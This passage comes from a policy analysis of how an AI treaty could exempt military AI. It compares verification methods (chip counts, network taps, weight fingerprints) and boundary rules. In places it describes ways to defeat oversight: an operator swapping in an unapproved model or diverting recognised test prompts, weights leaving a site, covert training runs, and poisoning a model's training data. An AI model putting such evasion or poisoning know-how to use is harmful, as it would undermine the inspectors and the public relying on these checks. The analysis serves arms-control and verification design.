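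Counting the chips that already exist would be a further problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had found the buildings for only 15%. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the number Amazon and Nvidia plan to install for US work at IL6 and above, so the count could be wrong by more chips than the exempt zone contains. Tracking every new chip from the factory would gradually make the old ones less important.

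Even at a known site, a satellite can't show where the boundary runs if classified and commercial machines share a building. Power use is also only a rough guide to computing capacity. At the two ratios found earlier for Huawei's and OpenAI's data centres, 10 megawatts could support about 4,800 or about 12,500 H100 equivalents. Governments that want a better figure need a declaration and some way to check it.

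### Monitoring the perimeter

Inspectors who know how many chips a site holds still need evidence that nobody is using them for a prohibited training run. Training usually involves much more communication between chips than answering questions does. Thousands of chips training one model continually exchange the adjustments they calculate, whereas a small group of chips with a complete copy of a finished model can answer questions on its own.

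Scher and colleagues would use this difference by limiting the speed of connections between chips or between chips and the data centre's network. A group of chips could then run a model but would have trouble joining other groups to train one. Harack cites work by Scher and Thiergart suggesting that such arrangements could make a prohibited activity about a hundred times more expensive.

A defence ministry may find this check the easiest to accept, because inspectors would examine cables and switches and wouldn't need to look at the data. However, slow connections would also hinder the host's large fine-tuning projects and models too big for one group of chips. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter fallback: if inspectors can't get enough assurance, the owner must turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

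Inspectors could learn more by recording network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for capturing everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The device captures traffic through taps placed on the network connections and processes it so that both sides can trust the record. The design is schematic. It would provide evidence about a known cluster, but inspectors would need other methods to find hidden ones.

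Traffic crossing the perimeter of a classified site would be encrypted. Baker and colleagues note that a tap on encrypted traffic is useful only if the operator shares the key, and a government would almost certainly refuse to do so for its military communications. Inspectors would then know how much data had passed but not what it contained.

The amount of data leaving the site wouldn't by itself reveal whether weights had left. At roughly four bytes a token, the 940 billion tokens a day estimated earlier for one third of Amazon's planned government capacity come to 3.8 terabytes of text. A limit loose enough for that traffic would also let someone send out a frontier model with a trillion weights, which takes up two terabytes, in about half a day. Someone could also carry the weights out on a disk.

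Even crude measurements may reveal military information. If a targeting system's power use suddenly rose, a rival might guess that an attack was coming. One solution is to delay releasing the readings, perhaps by publishing monthly totals after three months. Harack observes that states may want delays between an activity and its verification for such reasons. But the delay could let an armed force finish a prohibited training run before anyone noticed.

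### Matching weights to a civilian copy

If an agreement requires safety tests, inspectors must also check that the tests were done. When a classified cloud runs an ordinary commercial model, its government may be willing to prove that civilian testers have already examined the same weights. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make such claims credible without exposing state or company secrets.

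The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The hash of a file of weights *w*, written *H*(*w*), might be a string of 64 characters. Identical files always give the same string, and changing one weight gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string, and finding a second file that gives the same string is practically impossible.

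A check could work as follows:

1. Civilian evaluators test a model and add its fingerprint to a list of approved models.
2. A device that both governments trust calculates the fingerprint of the weights running in the classified cloud.
3. The device reports only whether that fingerprint is on the list.

The yes-or-no answer hides exactly which model version the armed force uses. If the device reported the fingerprint itself, a rival could match it to that of a commercial model and then search its own copy of that model for weaknesses.

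The difficult part is confirming that the fingerprint belongs to the model that is running. An operator could keep an approved file on a disk for the device to check, and load a different model onto the chips. Inspectors could send test questions and compare the answers with the civilian copy's, but the operator might recognise the tests and send them to the approved model.

Some AI chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, that can sign a statement about the program they are running. This could link the fingerprint to the computation if the chip's security is good enough. Baker and colleagues doubt that it is, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. A government would also worry that a foreign-made chip might leak secrets.

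Inspectors could instead repeat a sample of the computations on trusted machines. Harack proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build and secure together. Owners would submit encrypted data, the centre would check it against the earlier fingerprints and run the agreed tests, and only the results would leave. A government might send commercial weights there, but it is much less likely to send a list of targets and the questions its officers asked about them.

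The fingerprint also requires an exact match. Fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint, as does merging an adapter into the weights or compressing them to use less memory. If the adapter is a separate file, the base model can still match, but inspectors would learn nothing about the adapter. Inspectors couldn't tell from a failed match whether somebody had made a harmless technical change or trained the model on thousands of secret reports. Even if the fingerprint matches, a different model could be running on machines the device can't monitor.

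Some parts of this have worked in practice. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing to run private safety evaluations. Developers have also released a limited open-source tool that certifies how a model was produced. But these were tests among willing partners, and making the methods work against a military operator with a reason to cheat and a state's resources would be much harder.

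### Six layers at a classified site

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers of verification. Once fully developed, each layer is supposed to be able to check compliance largely independently of the others, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole system. They designed the layers for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Most of the layers would be weaker at a classified site.

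| Layer | How it works | Likely position at an exempt site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Possible if the host trusts the chips and limits what leaves |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Acceptable at the perimeter, probably not inside |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Delayed totals might be acceptable; a full list of the work would not |
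| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Needs a legal way to report them to foreigners |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Acceptable only on a few agreed subjects |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Already happens without permission |

The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret training run on that scale would once have required several hundred people to keep quiet. As they expected, AI now does more of the work, which reduces the number of possible witnesses. Workers at a classified site have also passed background checks, and one who told a foreign inspector about an illegal training run might go to prison for espionage. A treaty would have to create a protected way to report that one type of violation.

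In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the chip features, taps and sensors could probably still be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. Harack was more optimistic and thought serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. He expected devices outside the chips to be ready sooner than new features inside them, perhaps after only several months of focused effort, because the devices use simpler components and can be added to existing data centres.

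Harack also suggests studying data centres in containers that inspectors could verify before an armed force moved them to undisclosed locations. This approach might suit the Pentagon's planned "data centers in a box". Inspectors would know what was in each container but not which unit had it. They would still have to trust the seals and monitoring equipment after the container left.

### Why military AI is a hard case

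In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 weapons technologies to explain why some are much harder to control than others. They consider how easily outsiders can tell military versions of each technology from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it (integration).

Low distinguishability means inspectors need to look more closely, and high integration makes a close look more likely to reveal unrelated secrets. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where they place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement they find for any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

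Nuclear technology has only one of the two problems. A civilian plant can produce material for a bomb, so inspectors need detailed access. But the technology has few uses outside power stations and weapons, and the plants are fairly isolated, so inspectors can study a country's enrichment plant in detail without learning much about its army. This helps explain why governments accepted IAEA inspections, and why the nuclear precedents may make AI verification look easier than it is.

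Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The same model can serve a hospital and a military headquarters, and any difference may be hidden in its software. AI is also spreading through so many military and commercial systems that an inspection could reveal far more than the agreement requires.

The environment test makes the two sides of the boundary easier to distinguish because it depends on where software runs rather than on the software itself. It helps less with integration, because different agencies' applications can share servers in a Secret cloud, and an inspector who looked closely at one could learn about the others. Counting the chips reveals much less than examining what they compute, so declarations and restricted cables have better prospects than traffic taps inside the cluster.

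Their evidence doesn't settle what would happen with chips. They study weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately leave out components such as microprocessors. Only five technologies fall into the dead zone, and political disputes also affected some of the negotiations over them. Still, their history of long-range rockets suggests a practical way to improve the environment test.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected. By the early 1970s, missiles were mostly in hardened silos, while space rockets still took off from large open launch sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the talks that produced the first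 limits on strategic missiles.

Classified AI could become easier to distinguish in a similar way if governments put it in separate buildings. Harack advises states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit them with less risk. A treaty could list large sites as exempt only if they were in separate buildings. Governments would lose some of the savings from sharing commercial data centres, and their rivals would know more about which sites to attack in a war.

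## Alternative boundaries and combined rules

Putting classified AI in separate buildings would make the environment test easier to check, but the test would still misclassify some uses. For example, it would exempt a Treasury analyst using classified AI but not military planning on an unclassified network. A drafter could instead define a military instance by its purpose, users, model or location.

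### Purpose and users

A purpose rule might read:

> An instance is military while people use it to prepare, plan or carry out military operations, or to make weapons for armed forces.

The best argument for this rule is that it describes the exemption's purpose. It nearly repeats the rough definition used to reach the verdicts on the nine deployments, so it is bound to match almost all of them.

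Its main weakness is that outsiders can't see a purpose, and one instance can have several at once. On GenAI.mil, one officer may be planning an exercise while another fills in a travel form. An official or executive quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) expected people on unclassified systems to make PowerPoint slides, not autonomous weapons. The article also raised the question of how anyone could ensure that the Pentagon was complying with its terms. A foreign government would know much less than a supplier does.

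A drafter could try to define the exemption by a system's behaviour instead of its purpose. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) proposes two criteria for AI weapons. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. It must also help to decide or advise on the use of lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it. These criteria would cover Maven's targeting and the attack drone but not the travel forms. However, they are meant to identify systems that need more oversight, so an exemption based on them would remove those same systems from the agreement.

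A user rule might read:

> An instance is military if its only users are members of a Party's armed forces and contractors working for them.

A rule based on who uses a system has the advantage that a government already knows whom it employs and who can log in. The rule also covers military systems outside classified clouds, including drones.

The main weakness of a user rule is its breadth. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to give three million civilian and military personnel the leading models at all classification levels. A user rule would exempt all of that, including the software a commissary uses to order food. But it would leave out nuclear weapons designers, because they work for the Energy Department.

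"Contractors" is also hard to define, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all contractors. The words "working for them" keep Google's ordinary office tools outside the exemption, but an inspector would have to ask what each engineer was working on, which is a question about purpose.

### Named models

A third rule relies on the weights:

> An instance is military if it runs weights that a Party has named in an annex.

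The best argument for listing exempt models by file fingerprint in an annex is precision, because a file either matches a listed fingerprint or doesn't. The rule would suit a drone's target-recognition model that has no civilian copies. It works badly for commercial models, because the annex would also exempt every civilian copy of the same weights. The annex would also go out of date quickly, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows.

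If negotiators had finished the annex in January 2026, they would have named Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks, since Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

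Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. All of the Maven work had moved months earlier. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre, states that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether by early October. The annex's only entry for those networks would have been wrong within nine months.

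Performance was not the reason for the change. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) thought Claude was much better for warfare than its rivals, which might need months to come close. Michael, who had reason to play down the difficulty of switching, said that workflows on the different models were very similar and that he expected minimal disruption (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The courts could have complicated the annex further. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in late August, and a government that had removed Claude from the list in spring might then have wondered whether to restore it. A month later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

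Even without a dispute, the list of exempt models would need constant updates. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its Top Secret cloud. The Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of public release. If four developers each released a new version every three months, the annex would need 16 new entries a year, not counting fine-tuned versions. Naming a whole family, such as "ChatGPT", would avoid these updates, but it would also exempt the version the public uses.

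A register of models also creates a security problem. Cheverton (2025) warns in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* that even a register that omits military models could help hostile actors by listing the commercial models on which the military ones are built.

### Listed facilities

The fourth rival is the closest to the environment test:

> An instance is military if it runs at a site that a Party has listed as military.

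Inspectors would know which sites to visit and could count the chips there, much as they knew which existing reactors India had opened to inspection. The rule also works for a state with no commercial classified cloud.

Unlike the environment test, a list of exempt sites doesn't require any classified work at the site. A government could list a commercial data centre and exempt every chatbot in it. Armed forces would also worry about giving rivals a list of places to bomb. Iran has already targeted an AWS facility in Bahrain, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026).

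### Separate models for armed forces

All these rules would be easier to write if armed forces stopped using the same models as everyone else. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

Part of their case is that developers train commercial models on information about ordinary people that can also help an armed force find and follow them. Developers scrape this information from the web or buy it from data brokers. Hostile states can use the models this way too, since anyone can buy access, and attackers can sometimes extract training data by studying a model's answers.

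The other part concerns sabotage. Armed forces normally require traceability, meaning a record of every component of a system and where it came from. Nobody has such a record for a commercial model, whose training may involve billions of web pages and many anonymous workers. An attacker could plant pages that make the model misbehave in particular circumstances. Fortune reports a similar concern from Michael, that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military.

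Khlaaf and colleagues caution that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract data from it. They recommend finding out whether armed forces can build such models without commercial sources and whether the results would be more accurate.

Others want separate models for different reasons. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests government-led development or open-weight models designed for defence, so that elected officials and military leaders decide how forces use AI. The Royal Australian Air Force teaches that general-purpose models don't meet battlefield requirements. Forces at the front may lose their connection to a distant data centre, and a model trained mainly on public text may have little information about sequencing an air raid.

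The Pentagon answers that it must keep up with commercial AI. The Department of War strategy rejects working with models that are "months or years old" and proposes to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. The department's AI office, CDAO, calls its policy "commercial-first".

A rough calculation supports this position. Smack Technologies, a start-up that wants to be a frontier laboratory for national security, raised $32 million in March. At 2025 prices, that would buy about a thousand H100 chips if the company spent nothing on staff or electricity. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about 40 years to match the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4. A government could spend far more than Smack, but it would duplicate work that companies have already paid for.

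Investors in these start-ups don't expect them to match the largest models. Sherman Williams, whose fund backs defence companies, told Defense One that a model 85% as capable as GPT-5 is better if it works on a damaged battlefield network and GPT-5 is unavailable. He also said the start-ups were making open-source models usable in classified settings, not trying to out-train OpenAI. Much of what the industry calls military-specific AI therefore begins with civilian weights.

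The capability argument is strong for general planning and analysis, but much weaker for a small model that only has to recognise tanks. Users' expectations may strengthen it further. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that government users can now have AI on a par with commercial products and may come to expect it. A treaty requiring complete separation would forbid most of the AI the Pentagon now runs and leave other states with no civilian copies to test.

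### A combined rule

A workable rule probably has to accept shared weights and limit what the exemption can do. It might read:

> 1. The model duties in this Agreement apply to all weights, wherever they are.
> 2. The instance duties do not bind a Party for an instance that runs only on machines accredited for classified information at a site the Party has listed, except for duties that the Agreement applies to every instance.
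> 3. Each Party declares the computing capacity of its listed sites and keeps the total within its cap.
> 4. A Party that trains or substantially alters weights at a listed site reports this within 90 days, and again before the weights leave the site.

The last sentence of paragraph 2 is for dangers that need only one copy, such as unsupervised AI research.

"Substantially alters" needs a definition. One option is any training that uses more than 10^21 operations, which is about 170 million tokens for a trillion-weight model. But much less training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The definition should therefore also include any training that makes a model fail a safety test it previously passed.

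**Model duties everywhere.** A defence ministry would object that limits on developers also limit what it can buy. Cheverton makes this point about civil regulation, which can shape the market for general-purpose models even when defence users are formally exempt. The objection is true, but a waiver for military copies would help only a government that trained its own large models, since commercial developers would still have to comply. Safety tests before public release need not delay the Pentagon, whose 30-day clock starts at release.

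A verifier might object that a limit on training compute doesn't reliably limit ability. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that compute is a poor guide to ability, because developers have reproduced the abilities of large models with much less of it. The parties would have to lower the limit as training methods improved. Mandatory safety tests don't depend on a model's size, but they work only for declared models.

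An agreement could instead waive its instance duties only at listed classified sites. Commanders would object that this leaves out drones and unclassified planning, and that the list shows an enemy what to attack. Putting the list in a confidential annex would reduce that risk, and satellites can find the largest sites anyway. For drones, the agreement could apply the duties only to models trained with more than, say, 10^22 operations, which would probably exclude a simple image-recognition model on a cheap drone. Unclassified planning would stay under the duties unless the armed force moved it to a listed site.

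Verifiers and other outsiders cannot see how an exempt instance behaves, and no clause can change that without removing the exemption. The combined rule limits the damage by keeping some duties in force at the listed sites and restricting how many instances can run there.

**The declared cap.** The cap could constrain the military in a long war. On the assumptions used earlier for Amazon's planned capacity, a cap equivalent to 100,000 H100s would allow about 430 billion tokens a day, more than 20 times Maven's reported use. Large teams of AI agents could eventually use up that margin, so the parties would need to schedule increases. Suspending the cap in wartime would be simpler, but a government could then use a minor conflict to escape it.

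A cap also gives officials a reason to keep other work out. If Treasury analysis and contractors' timesheets count against the same allowance as targeting, the armed forces will want that work done elsewhere.

Verification is difficult because investigators may be unable to trace some existing chips. But under the combined rule, an undeclared classified site breaks the agreement whatever it computes, at least if it exceeds the 16-chip monitoring threshold, so investigators would only need evidence that the site exists. Under the environment test, a government caught with such a site could say that it had accredited the machines the week before.

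**Reports on altered weights.** Armed forces would fear that reports could reveal new programmes, so the reports should give only the date, the amount of training and the results of the required safety tests, not the data or the purpose. The tests would still be a burden. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. If companies begin training many military versions of their models on classified data, as The Decoder says the Pentagon plans, the department will need more testers with or without a treaty.

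The verifier has the stronger objection. A thousand H100s could perform 10^21 operations in about 42 minutes, and monthly power readings would never show it. Inspectors would have to depend on whistleblowers, intelligence and records found after an accident. The duty wouldn't stop a government determined to hide the training, but it would give an honest government a procedure to follow and make it a violation to release altered weights into civilian use without telling anyone.

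### The nine cases under each rule

The comparison assumes that the annex of named models is up to date and includes every model that armed forces and weapons laboratories run. It also assumes that governments list their classified sites but not shared commercial ones.

| Case | Environment test | Purpose | User | Named model | Listed facility | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maven, classified | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
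| 2. Maven, unclassified | Missed | Correct | Correct | Correct | Missed | Missed |
| 3. GenAI.mil | Operations missed | Correct, if someone can sort each use | Office work wrongly exempted | Office work wrongly exempted | Operations missed | Operations missed |
| 4. Support at IL4 | Missed | Correct | Correct | Correct | Missed | Missed |
| 5. Cheap drone | Missed | Correct | Correct | Correct | Missed | Missed, unless the duties exclude small models |
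| 6. Commercial services | Missed unless accredited | Correct | Missed if civilians share the instance | Correct, but the public's copies are exempt too | Missed | Missed |
| 7. Nuclear security agency's cloud | General science wrongly exempted | Correct | Weapons design missed | General science wrongly exempted | General science wrongly exempted | General science wrongly exempted |
| 8. Contractors' classified work | Exempt, disputed | Exempt, disputed | Exempt, disputed | Exempt, disputed | Exempt, disputed | Exempt, disputed |
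| 9. Civilian agencies' analysis | Wrongly exempted | Correct | Correct | Wrongly exempted if the model is listed | Wrongly exempted | Wrongly exempted |

The combined rule makes nearly the same sorting errors as the environment test, because both draw the line around the same kind of machines. But each error matters less under the combined rule. General science in the nuclear security agency's cloud would still escape the instance duties, though it would use up capped capacity, and the agency would have to report any model it trained there.

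The purpose rule performs best in the table, and would be the obvious choice if every government told the truth about its systems and knew how all its staff used them.

### Scores on the five criteria

In the next table, a rule scores 2 if it mostly meets the criterion, 1 if it partly meets it and 0 if it fails. The scores are judgements about where each rule draws the boundary. They exclude the combined rule's duty to report altered weights, which would score poorly on checking.

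| Rule | Clarity | Match with the exemption's purpose | Resistance to manipulation | Checking without secrets | Use by every party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment test | 2: a written accreditation is in force or it isn't | 1: gets classified targeting right but misses unclassified operations | 1: shuts out public services but lets a government accredit more machines | 1: inspectors can count machines but may not see the accreditation papers | 1: any state can accredit, but each sets its own standard |
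| Purpose | 0: one instance can have several purposes at once | 2: follows the reason for the exemption | 0: an official can rewrite the stated purpose | 0: inspectors would need to read questions and orders | 2: needs no special cloud or approval system |
| User | 1: soldiers are easy to identify, contractors less so | 1: includes the drone but also the commissary | 1: a government can hire a research team as contractors | 0: inspectors would need lists of users | 2: every state knows who serves in its forces |
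| Named model | 2: a fingerprint matches or it doesn't | 0: exempts civilian copies | 0: a government can name a popular commercial model | 1: works only where a trusted device can reach the weights | 1: any state can name models, but few could keep up with new versions |
| Listed facility | 2: a site is on the list or it isn't | 1: misses field systems and exempts everyone at the site | 0: a government can list a commercial data centre | 2: inspectors can visit the site and count chips | 2: a ministry's own server room can qualify |
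| Combined rule | 2: requires both a listing and an accreditation | 1: repeats most of the environment test's errors | 2: each new use takes up capped capacity | 2: inspectors can compare chips with the declaration | 1: any state can list sites, but the parties must agree on unequal caps |

The combined rule scores 8 in total, the listed-facility rule 7, the environment test 6, the user rule 5, and the other two 4 each. These totals weight all five criteria equally, which few governments would do. The zeros are more informative, because a boundary that fails completely on one criterion may be unusable however well it does on the others. Only the environment test and the combined rule have no zeros.

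The combined rule's lead over the environment test depends on the cap. If the major powers agreed to declare their capacity but refused to limit it, the combined rule's score for resistance to manipulation would fall to 1. Other governments could then watch the exempt zone grow but would have no grounds under the agreement to object.
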